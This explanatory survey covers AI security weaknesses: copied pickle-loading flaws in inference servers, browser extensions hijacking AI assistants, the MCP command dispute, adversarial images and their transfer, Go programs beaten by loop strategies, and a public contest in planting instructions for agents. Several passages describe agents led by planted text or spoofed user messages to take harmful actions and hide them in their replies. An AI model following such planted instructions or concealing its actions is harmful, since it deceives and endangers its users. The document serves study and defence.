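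Oligo's evidence that the code was copied is strong for some projects and weak for others. The faulty file in SGLang begins with a note that its developers adapted it from vLLM, and Modular borrowed from both projects. Oligo gives no comparable evidence that NVIDIA copied its code or that vLLM copied Meta's. The NVIDIA and vLLM developers may have made the same mistake independently by choosing the same convenient function.

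The number of servers attackers could have reached is also unclear. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections exposed on the public internet, some clearly belonging to inference servers in use. But other software also uses ZeroMQ, and an exposed connection allows this attack only if the program behind it loads pickle data. CISA recorded in May 2025 that it knew of no exploitation of the vLLM flaw, though a successful attack would give the attacker total control of the component.

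### When a plain bug looks like a weakness of AI

Anthropic could have fixed the forged-click flaw for all users by updating one extension. For ShadowMQ, each affected project had to patch its own code, and each operator then had to install the patch. Meta's October 2024 patch did not fix vLLM, whose flaw Oligo disclosed seven months later.

The attack on SGLang would work whichever model the server had loaded, and much the same attack would work on an unrepaired copy of Max Server. The two servers have the same flaw because one contains code copied from the other. The attack would fail against a server that accepts only plain data, even with the same model loaded. ShadowMQ is therefore a flaw in a shared component rather than a weakness that AI systems share. Unusually for a component, it spread partly as pasted text, so no single update could replace every copy.

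Companies can also make similar mistakes without any copying. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reports that the security company Forever Security used one extension to reach the assistants in five products, including Claude in Chrome. In each product, the part of the assistant inside the browser accepts commands from one trusted web page, and the extension needed only two common permissions to take over that page.

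The consequences differed greatly between products. The extension could read files and switch on the camera and microphone in Google's Chrome, while in Claude in Chrome it could direct the agent but not read files on the computer. Google fixed Chrome in January 2026 and Microsoft fixed Edge in July. The findings for the other three products have no CVE identifiers and rest on Forever Security's own account. Although the same idea worked against all five products, each company could fix its own without changing how its model learns.

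News coverage sometimes treats such cases as one flaw. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) does this with the forged click and three other attacks from July 2026, one of which involved poisoned memory. The attacks are related, because an agent with access to a user's accounts makes almost any fault more damaging. But checking for forged clicks would not protect an assistant whose memory an attacker can alter, so calling them one flaw makes the available fixes harder to see.

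### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard for connecting models to tools. An application that supports it communicates with MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools for tasks such as searching a folder or querying a database. If the server is on the user's computer, the application can start it by running a command stored in its settings. In April 2026, security researchers described command execution in MCP as a design flaw, while the protocol's maintainers said the behaviour was intended.

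The argument for calling it a design flaw is that anyone who can change those settings can run a program of their choice, and many applications rely on the same protocol. If each developer has to add their own safeguard, some will forget. A safeguard in the standard code, such as a list of permitted programs or a request for the user's consent, could protect many applications at once.

On the other side, the setting is meant to start programs. The people who write a standard can't know which programs each user needs, and someone who can edit the settings on a computer may be able to do harm without MCP. If an application lets strangers fill in the command, for example through a web form, its developers have made the mistake.

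A case from November 2025 gives some support to both positions. The security company Knostic showed that a hostile MCP server could insert fake login pages into the browser built into Cursor, an AI code editor, and steal the passwords people typed there. The attack began only after the user had downloaded and run the server, which supports the maintainers' argument. But most users would have had little chance of recognising what the server could do.

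If this behaviour is a design flaw, it is a shared-component flaw, and the maintainers should change the protocol or its standard code. If the behaviour is acceptable, each application that exposes the setting to strangers has a system-specific flaw, which its developers should fix. Either way, it is not a shared weakness of models, because the application runs the command whichever model it uses. A model could still become part of an attack if an agent had permission to edit its own settings and followed a planted instruction to do so.

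ShadowMQ is a useful precedent. The ZeroMQ function that loads pickle also did what its developers intended, and Oligo complains that documentation rarely warns about such functions. According to The Hacker News, the issue has since been addressed in the Python library that contains the function. Safer defaults in shared code seem worthwhile even when the existing behaviour is intentional, as long as developers can still use the feature.

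### Defences

Claude for Chrome accepted a click, and the inference servers accepted a message, without verifying who sent it. Code reviewers can look for this mistake wherever a program takes requests from outside. They need to check copied code as carefully as new code, because the original developers may have written it for a private network. They also need to check AI-written code this carefully, because Oligo says AI tools tend to repeat common examples whether or not they are safe.

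An operator can use an inventory of components to find which products contain a faulty library and which version each one uses. However, an ordinary list of installed packages would miss much of ShadowMQ because it would not show that SGLang's faulty code came from vLLM. Developers can record where they copied files from, and reviewers can search the code for the unsafe function.

The inventory should also include model files. Smith and Ingram (2025) note in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models, which used pickle to run hidden code, on the sharing site Hugging Face. People were still finding such files there a year later. Smith and Ingram recommend testing models in isolation before use and using checksums or digital signatures, which show whether a file is the one its maker published.

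Installing security updates quickly fixes known flaws before more attackers learn to use them, but an updated program can keep some of its old behaviour. The machine-learning library Keras added a safe loading mode, but Smith and Ingram report that it still loaded older model files in the old, vulnerable way. Updates also need to come from a trustworthy source. In late 2022, attackers published a malicious package under the same name as a component of the PyTorch library, and the standard installation tool installed theirs by default.

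Least privilege means giving each program only the access it needs. For an inference server, this includes keeping its internal connections off the public internet, which also helps when no patch exists. For Claude for Chrome, The Hacker News recommended turning off "Act without asking" and reviewing every extension that can change claude.ai. Turning the setting off restores the approval step but does not prevent the forged click.

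An approval step protects the user only if the attacker can't approve the request too. *ThisBash Escape* (Weizman, Forever Security, November 2026) describes an attack through Claude Dispatch, which sends work to an agent on the user's computer. An extension that controlled claude.ai sent requests as if they came from the user and clicked the "Allow" buttons itself. Claude hesitated to install an unfamiliar package until further messages in the user's name reassured it. A more cautious model might have refused, but the software would still have let the attacker impersonate the user. Anthropic accepted the report as valid and planned to retire Dispatch, though Weizman says other Claude features rely on the same design.

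## Altered images that fool many classifiers

An image classifier is a model that assigns a label, such as "bus" or "stop sign", to a picture. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make classifiers mislabel pictures with changes too slight for people to notice. They altered photographs until AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled them all "ostrich". The average change was about 0.65 percent of the brightness range, and the method worked on every picture they tried. Unlike the forged click, these errors did not come from a coding mistake.

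Some images altered to fool one model also fooled others. Szegedy and colleagues split MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, into two halves and trained a separate network on each. When they altered test images just enough to fool the first network, the second misread 5.9 percent of them, compared with 2.4 percent of images with random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the changes from an average of 0.06 to 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the second network misread 43 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for random noise of that size. The rate at which altered images fool a second network is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the change.

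*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) found that images altered to fool one kind of model can also fool quite different kinds. A decision tree misread 87.42 percent of the digits the researchers had altered to fool logistic regression, a simple statistical method. A deep neural network was the most resistant, misreading between 0.82 and 38.27 percent of altered digits, depending on which model they were meant to fool. The changes were visible, but people can still read such digits.

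The same researchers trained their own model to imitate each of two hosted classifiers, one from Amazon and one from Google, using 800 queries. They then made Amazon's classifier misread 96.19 percent of altered inputs and Google's misread 88.94 percent. The result shows that an attacker does not need to see inside a model, but it is weaker evidence about independently trained models, because each copy was trained on the hosted classifier's outputs.

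### How small changes add up

Let x be a picture, written as a list of brightness values, and let f(x) be the label that a model gives it. An adversarial example is a picture x + d for which

f(x + d) ≠ f(x), and the size of d is at most e.

The bound e is meant to be small enough that the picture still shows the same thing. Researchers usually measure the size of d by the largest change to any one value, written ℓ∞, or by the square root of the sum of the squared changes, written ℓ2.

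*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear classifier to show why a small change to each pixel can be enough to fool a classifier. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a label based on the total. If someone changes the brightness of each of n pixels by e, always in the direction that lowers the total, and the weights have an average size of m, the total falls by e × m × n.

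In an invented example, a classifier takes pictures of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. A total above zero means "cat" and a total below zero means "dog". If a picture has a total of 0.4, changing one pixel by 0.01 moves the total by only 0.0001. Changing all 10,000 pixels by 0.01, each in the direction that reduces the total, lowers it by 1, to −0.6, and the label becomes "dog". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.01. In a picture of 100 pixels with weights of the same size, the deliberate change would also move the total by only 0.01.

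### One change for most images

Each change described so far was made for one picture. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found changes that each fool a network on most pictures. They computed each change from 10,000 photographs in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, and added it to 50,000 others. Each change altered brightness values by at most 10 on a scale of about 250. The table shows the share of pictures whose label changed.

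| Network for which they computed the change | Labels changed on that network | Labels changed on the five other networks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1% to 71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9% to 74.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% to 46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8% to 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% to 73.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% to 50.5% |

These figures slightly overstate the harm because they include changes from one wrong label to another. They still show that the weakness does not depend on the details of a particular picture. A change computed from 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, altered more than 30 percent of GoogLeNet's labels on new pictures. Most altered pictures also received one of a few labels, which the researchers think occupy large regions of the space of possible images.

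Retraining helped only a little. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F further on a mixture of altered and ordinary pictures, then computed a new universal change for it. The new change altered 76.2 percent of labels, compared with 93.7 percent before retraining.

### Why altered images transfer

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave much like linear classifiers, because developers favour nearly linear designs that are easy to train. Networks trained for the same task would then learn similar weights, so a change to an image that lines up with one network's weights would also line up with another's. To test this, they altered images of digits to fool a deep network, then gave them to a linear model and a model of a very different type. When the deep network and the linear model both misread a digit, they chose the same wrong answer 84.6 percent of the time,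 compared with 54.3 percent for the deep network and the other model. Choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would give about 11 percent agreement. Linear behaviour probably explains part of the agreement, but the researchers accept that it does not explain all of it.

Later measurements weakened the argument. Many deep networks are made up of a large number of linear pieces, and the argument assumes that a picture and its altered version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that many pieces separate altered pictures from the originals. The argument about small changes holds for a linear classifier, but a deep network may not be linear even over so short a distance.

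Another explanation is that the decision boundaries of different models, where the label switches from one class to another, lie close together. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the distance between these boundaries in models trained on digits. Starting from a typical digit and moving in a harmful direction, they reached one network's boundary after an ℓ2 distance of 1.64. A second network's boundary was on average 0.32 away from the first. Their attacks used changes of size 5, which easily cross both. The boundaries of different kinds of model were also close together in harmless directions.

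They also counted the independent directions of change that would fool a network. One simple network had about 44, and about 25 of those also fooled another network. For convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, the numbers were only about 15 and 2, so the overlap depends on the network's design.

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) argues that transfer depends solely on where the two models' boundaries lie. This is almost true by definition, since an altered picture fools a model when it crosses that model's boundary. The claim doesn't explain why separately trained models have boundaries in similar places.

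Two models can both be easy to fool without sharing attacks if they rely on different things in the picture. Tramèr and colleagues built an example with a linear classifier and a slightly more complex one, both trained to tell 3s from 7s. At first, many of the same altered images fooled both, with a transfer rate above 60 percent. The researchers then added a pattern to two central pixels that revealed the right answer but that only the more complex model could use, and retrained both models. Both were still easy to fool, but changes that fooled one no longer fooled the other.

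Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that models often rely on the same features. They define a feature as any quantity g(x) computed from a picture and adjusted to average zero. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × g(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero after someone makes the most damaging permitted change to every picture. Useful features that aren't robust help a model classify ordinary pictures, but a small change to a picture can make them point to the wrong class.

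Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, to test whether such features exist in real photographs. They altered each picture slightly so that an ordinary network put it in the wrong class, then labeled it with that class. For example, they labeled a picture of a dog "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They trained new networks only on these pictures and tested them on ordinary pictures with correct labels. When the researchers chose the wrong classes at random, accuracy was 63.3 percent, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and 10 percent for guessing.

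Those pictures might still have contained visible clues to the chosen class, so the researchers also ran a stricter version in which they gave all pictures of one class the same wrong label. Any visible clue would then lead the network to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7 percent, which is hard to explain unless the tiny changes contained real information about the classes.

This may also explain transfer, because models trained on similar pictures can learn the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the mislabelled pictures. Designs that learned more from them were also easier to fool with pictures altered for the original network. The explanation doesn't cover every case, and Ilyas and colleagues cite altered pictures built by Preetum Nakkiran that neither transfer nor contain anything a new network can learn from.

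These features may have some meaning to people. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the changes many networks produce for the same picture brought out recognisable shapes, including a frog. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study, cites tests in which people agreed with the machines' labels for some altered images more often than expected by chance.

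More recent work suggests that transfer depends on what models compute from the picture rather than on how they represent it internally. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. Picture changes designed for one network often fooled others too, but changes made directly to a network's internal values worked on that network and mostly failed on the others.

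To prove that this can happen, they consider two networks that always give the same answers, although one stores its internal values in a rotated form. Any change to the picture therefore affects both equally. But a change to the internal values points in a different direction in the second network. If the rotation is random and there are 500 internal values, the change has on average less than 4 percent of its original effect, and is as likely to help as to harm. Gupta and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models, where attacks written as text can also transfer.

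None of these explanations predicts how often attacks will transfer between two particular models. The image change computed for VGG-19 altered 53.6 percent of GoogLeNet's labels, while the one computed for GoogLeNet altered 39.8 percent of VGG-19's. These rates should be about equal if transfer depended only on how much two networks have in common. Most of the experiments used models trained on the same collection of pictures, or on parts of one collection, so they tested differences in design more thoroughly than differences in training data. Even so, the weakness is a shared one, because it appears in models with no common code or weights.

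### Training on altered images

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence. Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its average error on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for the most damaging change to each picture within the bound and reduces the error on the altered versions:

minimise the average, over all training pictures x, of the largest error on x + d, where the size of d is at most e.

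Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version of adversarial training that used a quick approximation of the most damaging change. Their network's error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent, but they tested it with the same quick method they had used in training. Stronger attacks later broke many defences that had done well in such tests. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, therefore tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, and also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular model.

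Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model still labels correctly when these attacks can alter each picture within the bound. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model on each test. A bound of 8/255 lets each brightness value change by up to 8 of 255 steps.

| Pictures and bound | Robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered pictures | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures |
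|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

Under the stricter test, even the best models misclassify about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images and more than a third of the ImageNet images. The newest model Bunzel found on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the table may miss more recent progress.

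The last two columns exaggerate the loss of accuracy from robustness, because the best ordinary models often have better designs or more training data. When Bunzel compared only models of exactly the same design, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by an average of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the test. He took the figures for ordinary models from published work and did not retrain those models under the same conditions. The average accuracy of robust models on unaltered ImageNet pictures rose from 62.56 percent for those published in 2019 to 77.35 percent for those from 2024.

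Under Ilyas and colleagues' account, adversarial training should reduce accuracy somewhat, because it stops a model from using features that are informative but fragile. They do not think this loss is inevitable for every task, and they describe an artificial task in which a model can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

### Guaranteed bounds

A classifier that scores well against AutoAttack may still fail against a better attack. Certified defences prove that no change below a certain size can alter the label the classifier gives a particular picture. One way to get such a proof is to limit the network's Lipschitz constant, a number L such that changing the input by some amount never changes the output by more than L times that amount. If the top label's score is far enough ahead of the others, a small change to the picture can't put another label first.

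Szegedy and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that small Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a change in input can change a network's output, would rule out adversarial examples. They calculated upper limits of between 2.75 and 11 on the constants for eight layers of AlexNet. The product of these limits is about 790,000, far too large for a useful guarantee. Developers now design networks to keep the constant small, and *LipNeXt* (2026) extends this approach to networks with billions of parameters.

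Randomized smoothing works with any classifier. It makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and takes the label that the classifier gives most often. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certified networks, gives the size of change that cannot alter the result, measured in ℓ2:

R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common labels, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is about 0.64. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 brightness values, so a change of this size spread evenly across them would move each by about 3 of 255 steps. If the vote were closer, with p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.4, R would fall to about 0.13.

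According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), these two approaches give the best results for changes measured in ℓ2. Smoothing takes a lot of computation because the classifier has to run thousands or tens of thousands of times for each picture. It also estimates the probabilities from a sample, so a certificate can be wrong, though *LipNeXt* puts the usual rate below 0.1 percent.

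Guarantees also cover fewer pictures as the permitted change grows. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares methods on CIFAR-10, measuring the size of a change by ℓ1, the sum of all the changes. The best earlier method in the comparison certified correct labels for 69.8 percent of pictures at a bound of 0.5, but only 29.2 percent at 3.0. The new method reaches 76.1 percent at 3.0, but it treats the network as linear near each picture, so its guarantees depend on how accurate that approximation is.

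### Road signs and cameras

In most of these experiments, researchers edited the digital picture directly. An attacker on the road has to alter a real object, which a camera records from changing distances and angles. The road-sign stickers described in NIST's guide showed that such an attack can work. A certified bound on tiny changes would offer little protection against stickers, because a sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount.

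*The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes a test in which researchers printed altered traffic signs and photographed them from several distances and angles. Four models classified all the unaltered signs correctly under these conditions, but some of the altered prints caused errors. The prints were on A4 paper, much smaller than real signs, so the attack's success rates may not apply to a car approaching a full-sized sign.

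*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports the first large-scale measurement of physical attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks from earlier research worked every time against particular functions of particular systems. Most did not work widely, and overall success was much lower than tests on research models had suggested.

One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly keep detected signs in memory. To hide a stop sign, an attacker may have to fool the classifier throughout the car's approach, because one correct detection could be enough to store the sign. The same memory could help an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, since a single false detection might persist.

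## A strategy that beats superhuman Go programs

Programs that play the board game Go offer a test of whether models stop making errors like those of image classifiers once they become much better than people at a task. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

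KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. It had beaten ELF OpenGo, an earlier program that had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program searches ahead before choosing a move. Search is measured in visits, each of which is roughly one future position examined.

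Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional when it doesn't search, and better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, they estimate that its rating is more than 600 points above that of the top-ranked human player. A player with a lead of that size normally wins about 97 percent of games.

### Training an opponent

Wang and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, using a much smaller network. The opponent started with random play and learned from its own moves in games against fixed copies of KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they gave the opponent no access to its weights. They started with early, weak versions of KataGo, then moved on to stronger versions and let KataGo search more as the opponent improved.

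The first opponent the researchers trained won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. The researchers then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the opponent lost all 1,600 test games. But the rule also forces KataGo to make a losing move in certain positions where passing is best.

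The researchers repeated the training against the protected version, and the new opponent learned a different strategy that also worked when they removed the rule. Training it took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The table shows its results against KataGo without the rule.

| KataGo's search per move | Opponent's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
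| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but it is not a practical defence. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Wang and colleagues examined ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move after 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight. But those positions came from games against an earlier version of the opponent, and the fully trained version set its traps more moves in advance. In five positions from games KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

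### The position that KataGo misjudges

The strategy depends on a position that is rare in normal play. KataGo's stones form a closed loop around a small enemy group, and the opponent surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo's network rates the loop as safe even when it is in danger. The program typically puts its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, and often corrects this estimate only one move before it loses the whole loop.

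To check that the loop causes the error, the researchers compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones. The difference broke the loop without changing the best move or the safety of any group, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network counts the empty points around a loop several times because it cannot detect when the count has returned to its starting point. Wang and colleagues found a few parts of the network that respond strongly to loops, but they did not establish why the error occurs.

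According to Wang and colleagues, someone who has played Go for only a few months might find the moves that save the loop, which is why the attacking program loses to amateurs. It gives up most of the board to set its trap, so it is far behind if the other player defends. A novice on the research team beat it. When the researchers let the public play against it online for a month, it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade, after more than 2,300 games.

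### One opponent and one idea

Wang and colleagues also ran the trained opponent, unchanged, against two other programs they expected to be superhuman. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 percent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 percent). These figures alone would suggest that the weakness is mainly specific to KataGo.

Human players' results suggest otherwise. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the opponent's games and then used the same idea without help from a computer. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the Go server KGS, and won again after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero with its search set to 100,000 visits. Other people have used the idea to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

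The 14 wins are weak evidence of a shared weakness, because the program on KGS was a customised KataGo. The wins against separately trained programs are better evidence, but Wang and colleagues do not give win rates against those programs, so it is unclear how reliably the strategy works on each one.

The trained opponent probably did badly against other programs because it plans its moves around KataGo's replies. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo often reply differently, so the plan fails. A person who understands the strategy can adjust to those replies.

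Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) make a more direct comparison in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, because they tested both an unchanged and an adapted attack on the same program. They trained a new Go program only on its own games, using a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which mostly combines information from neighbouring points. The original opponent won only 2.5 percent of games against the new program at 512 visits. After further training against the new program, the opponent won 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits, even though the extra search should have made the program harder to beat.

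Testing the new program against only the original opponent would therefore have missed most of the problem. The new program also misjudged loops. In one position that Black was winning, it gave White a 79.9 percent chance of victory. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the loop, the estimate fell to 1.7 percent.

High transfer, where the same altered pictures fool different image classifiers, is evidence that the classifiers share a weakness. In Go, the evidence is that different attacks all exploit the same misjudgement.

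### Three attempts at a defence

The transformer program was one of three defences that Tseng and colleagues tested. They wanted to know whether the convolutional network caused the vulnerability, since the other programs known to be vulnerable also appeared to use one. The transformer program was vulnerable too, so the convolutional network can't be the only cause. The remaining possible causes are training by self-play, which all these programs probably share, and neural networks more generally.

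As another defence, KataGo's developers began in December 2022 to start about 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions taken from the attack, and later increased the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original opponent stopped winning when KataGo used search. Wang and colleagues then trained that opponent further, and it won 47 percent of games against the May 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues trained another opponent that won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 version.

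They also found a new attack on that version, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rule against repeating a position stops it from recovering. This attack won 91 percent of games at 512 visits but far fewer when KataGo searched more.

In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from both new attacks to its training. By May, one attack's win rate had dropped from 65 percent to 3 percent and the other's from 91 percent to zero. But Tseng and colleagues then trained another opponent that exploited loops, and it won 75 percent of games against the May version at 4,096 visits.

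For the remaining defence, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained KataGo to beat the latest opponent and the opponent to beat the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the opponents it had trained against. The researchers then trained one more opponent against the final version.

| Defence | Original opponent's win rate | New opponent's win rate at 65,536 visits | Computing power to train the new opponent, as a share of the program's |
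|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on positions from attacks (May 2024 version) | 0% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% | 467% |

The last row does not show that attacking the transformer program took a lot of compute, because Tseng and colleagues had trained the program for a fairly short time and almost any opponent's compute would look large by comparison. The program was also weaker than KataGo. It played at about the level of top professionals and won two of its three games against professionals.

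The defences did make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues trained two more opponents against the final version from the nine rounds, without using the versions in between. These won 81 and 91 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 and 5 percent at 4,096. However, the opponent in the table won 42 percent of games at an even higher setting, so those low figures are weak evidence that the program was safe with more search.

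Training KataGo to resist known attacks also took relatively little computing power. Over the nine rounds, training the opponents took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues think a defence might succeed if researchers could find many more attacks using less computing power and train against them all. All the opponents in the nine rounds exploited loops, with variations in the size and position of the stones that would make little difference to a human defender. KataGo learned to handle each variation without learning a general defence against loops.

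People could also beat the defended programs. Pelrine beat the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits on the third attempt with one loop strategy, though another strategy took more than 20 attempts at only 512 visits. The transformer program was the easiest to beat, even at 65,536 visits.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a later design, which combines convolutional and transformer layers, cut the loop attack's average success rate from 70.44 to 23.91 percent. The study leaves other adversarial strategies to future research. The drop is encouraging, but KataGo's earlier defences also did well against known attacks before new ones beat them.

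### How far the result applies

Go is a closed game with fixed rules, and a program can practise it without limit. Few deployed systems work under such conditions, so the result may not apply to them.

Tseng and colleagues argue that defence should have been easier in Go. An attacker can only make legal moves, whereas someone attacking a language model can write almost anything. KataGo also plays far better than people. Because Go is a contest, learning to resist a hostile opponent need not conflict with learning to play well, as it may for image classifiers. The researchers also knew which weakness they wanted to remove, and it is simple enough to explain to a beginner. If simple defences fail in Go, there is little reason to assume they will work in settings without these advantages.

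KataGo can play millions of practice games against itself without exposing its misjudgment of loops. Both sides make the same error, so neither has much reason to create a loop.

The attackers had advantages too. They could run KataGo's network as often as they liked, and the opponent played about a million training games against copies of KataGo that did not change in response. A company that hosts its own model can limit queries, look for suspicious patterns and update the model during an attack. Tseng and colleagues suggest testing defences of this kind in Go. They also suggest other training methods that might find and remove such errors automatically, including one that has worked in the board game Stratego.

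The win rates and training costs are therefore weak evidence about other systems. There is also no reason to expect an equivalent of the loop in a language model, which learns mainly from human writing instead of self-play. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

Two lessons about testing do carry over. Excellent average performance is poor evidence of how a system will behave when someone is looking for its worst case, and a defence that stops known attacks may fail against attacks developed later. *AutoDojo* (2026), a test of defences for language-model agents, applies the second lesson by searching for new attacks against each defence.

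The weakness matters much less when nobody is trying to exploit it. Researchers still use KataGo to analyse games, as in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026). This is usually reasonable because loops are rare in ordinary play.

Go also has no equivalent of containment, because a bad move counts as soon as the program plays it.

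## A public contest in planting instructions for AI agents

In late 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan ran a public contest to attack 13 language models from nine companies, all working as agents. Contestants planted instructions for the agents to read, as in EchoLeak, and this worked at least once on every model. Unlike the Copilot cases, which involved one company's assistant, the contest could also show whether an attack on one company's model works on another's.

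*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reported the contest's results. Anthropic proposed the contest. OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and the UK AI Security Institute helped design it, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) advised on scoring.

Gray Swan had run a larger contest in spring 2025, with 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes against 22 models (Gray Swan, 2025). Zou reported in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about Gray Swan's contests, that 15 to 50 percent of attacks also worked on other models. The newer contest also required that the agent hide what it had done.

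### How the contest worked

Each scenario began with a conversation in which a user had given an agent an ordinary task. Contestants could write text in one place that a real attacker might control, such as an email, a comment in a code file or an advertisement on a web page. The text had to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In one scenario, the user asked about urgent emails, and contestants had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

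The contest had 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools for tasks such as shopping or managing a home. In 15, it worked on software, and in 8, it operated a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard.

The agent's final reply also had to give no sign of the attack, because most users read only that reply. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including concealment, with a pass mark of 7. Thirty-two scenarios used both checks, seven checked only the action, and two checked only the reply, so some recorded successes did not have to meet both conditions.

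Contestants did not know which model they were attacking. They could try an attack and read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for scoring. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes from 464 people. Their overall attack success rate of 3.2 percent is the number of successes divided by all attempts, including those not submitted. Dividing by submissions would give 12.8 percent.

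### Which agents failed

Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates exclude four scenarios from a pilot round. Contestants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 remaining scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. The Claude and GPT families were the hardest to attack, and within the Claude family the more capable models resisted attacks better.

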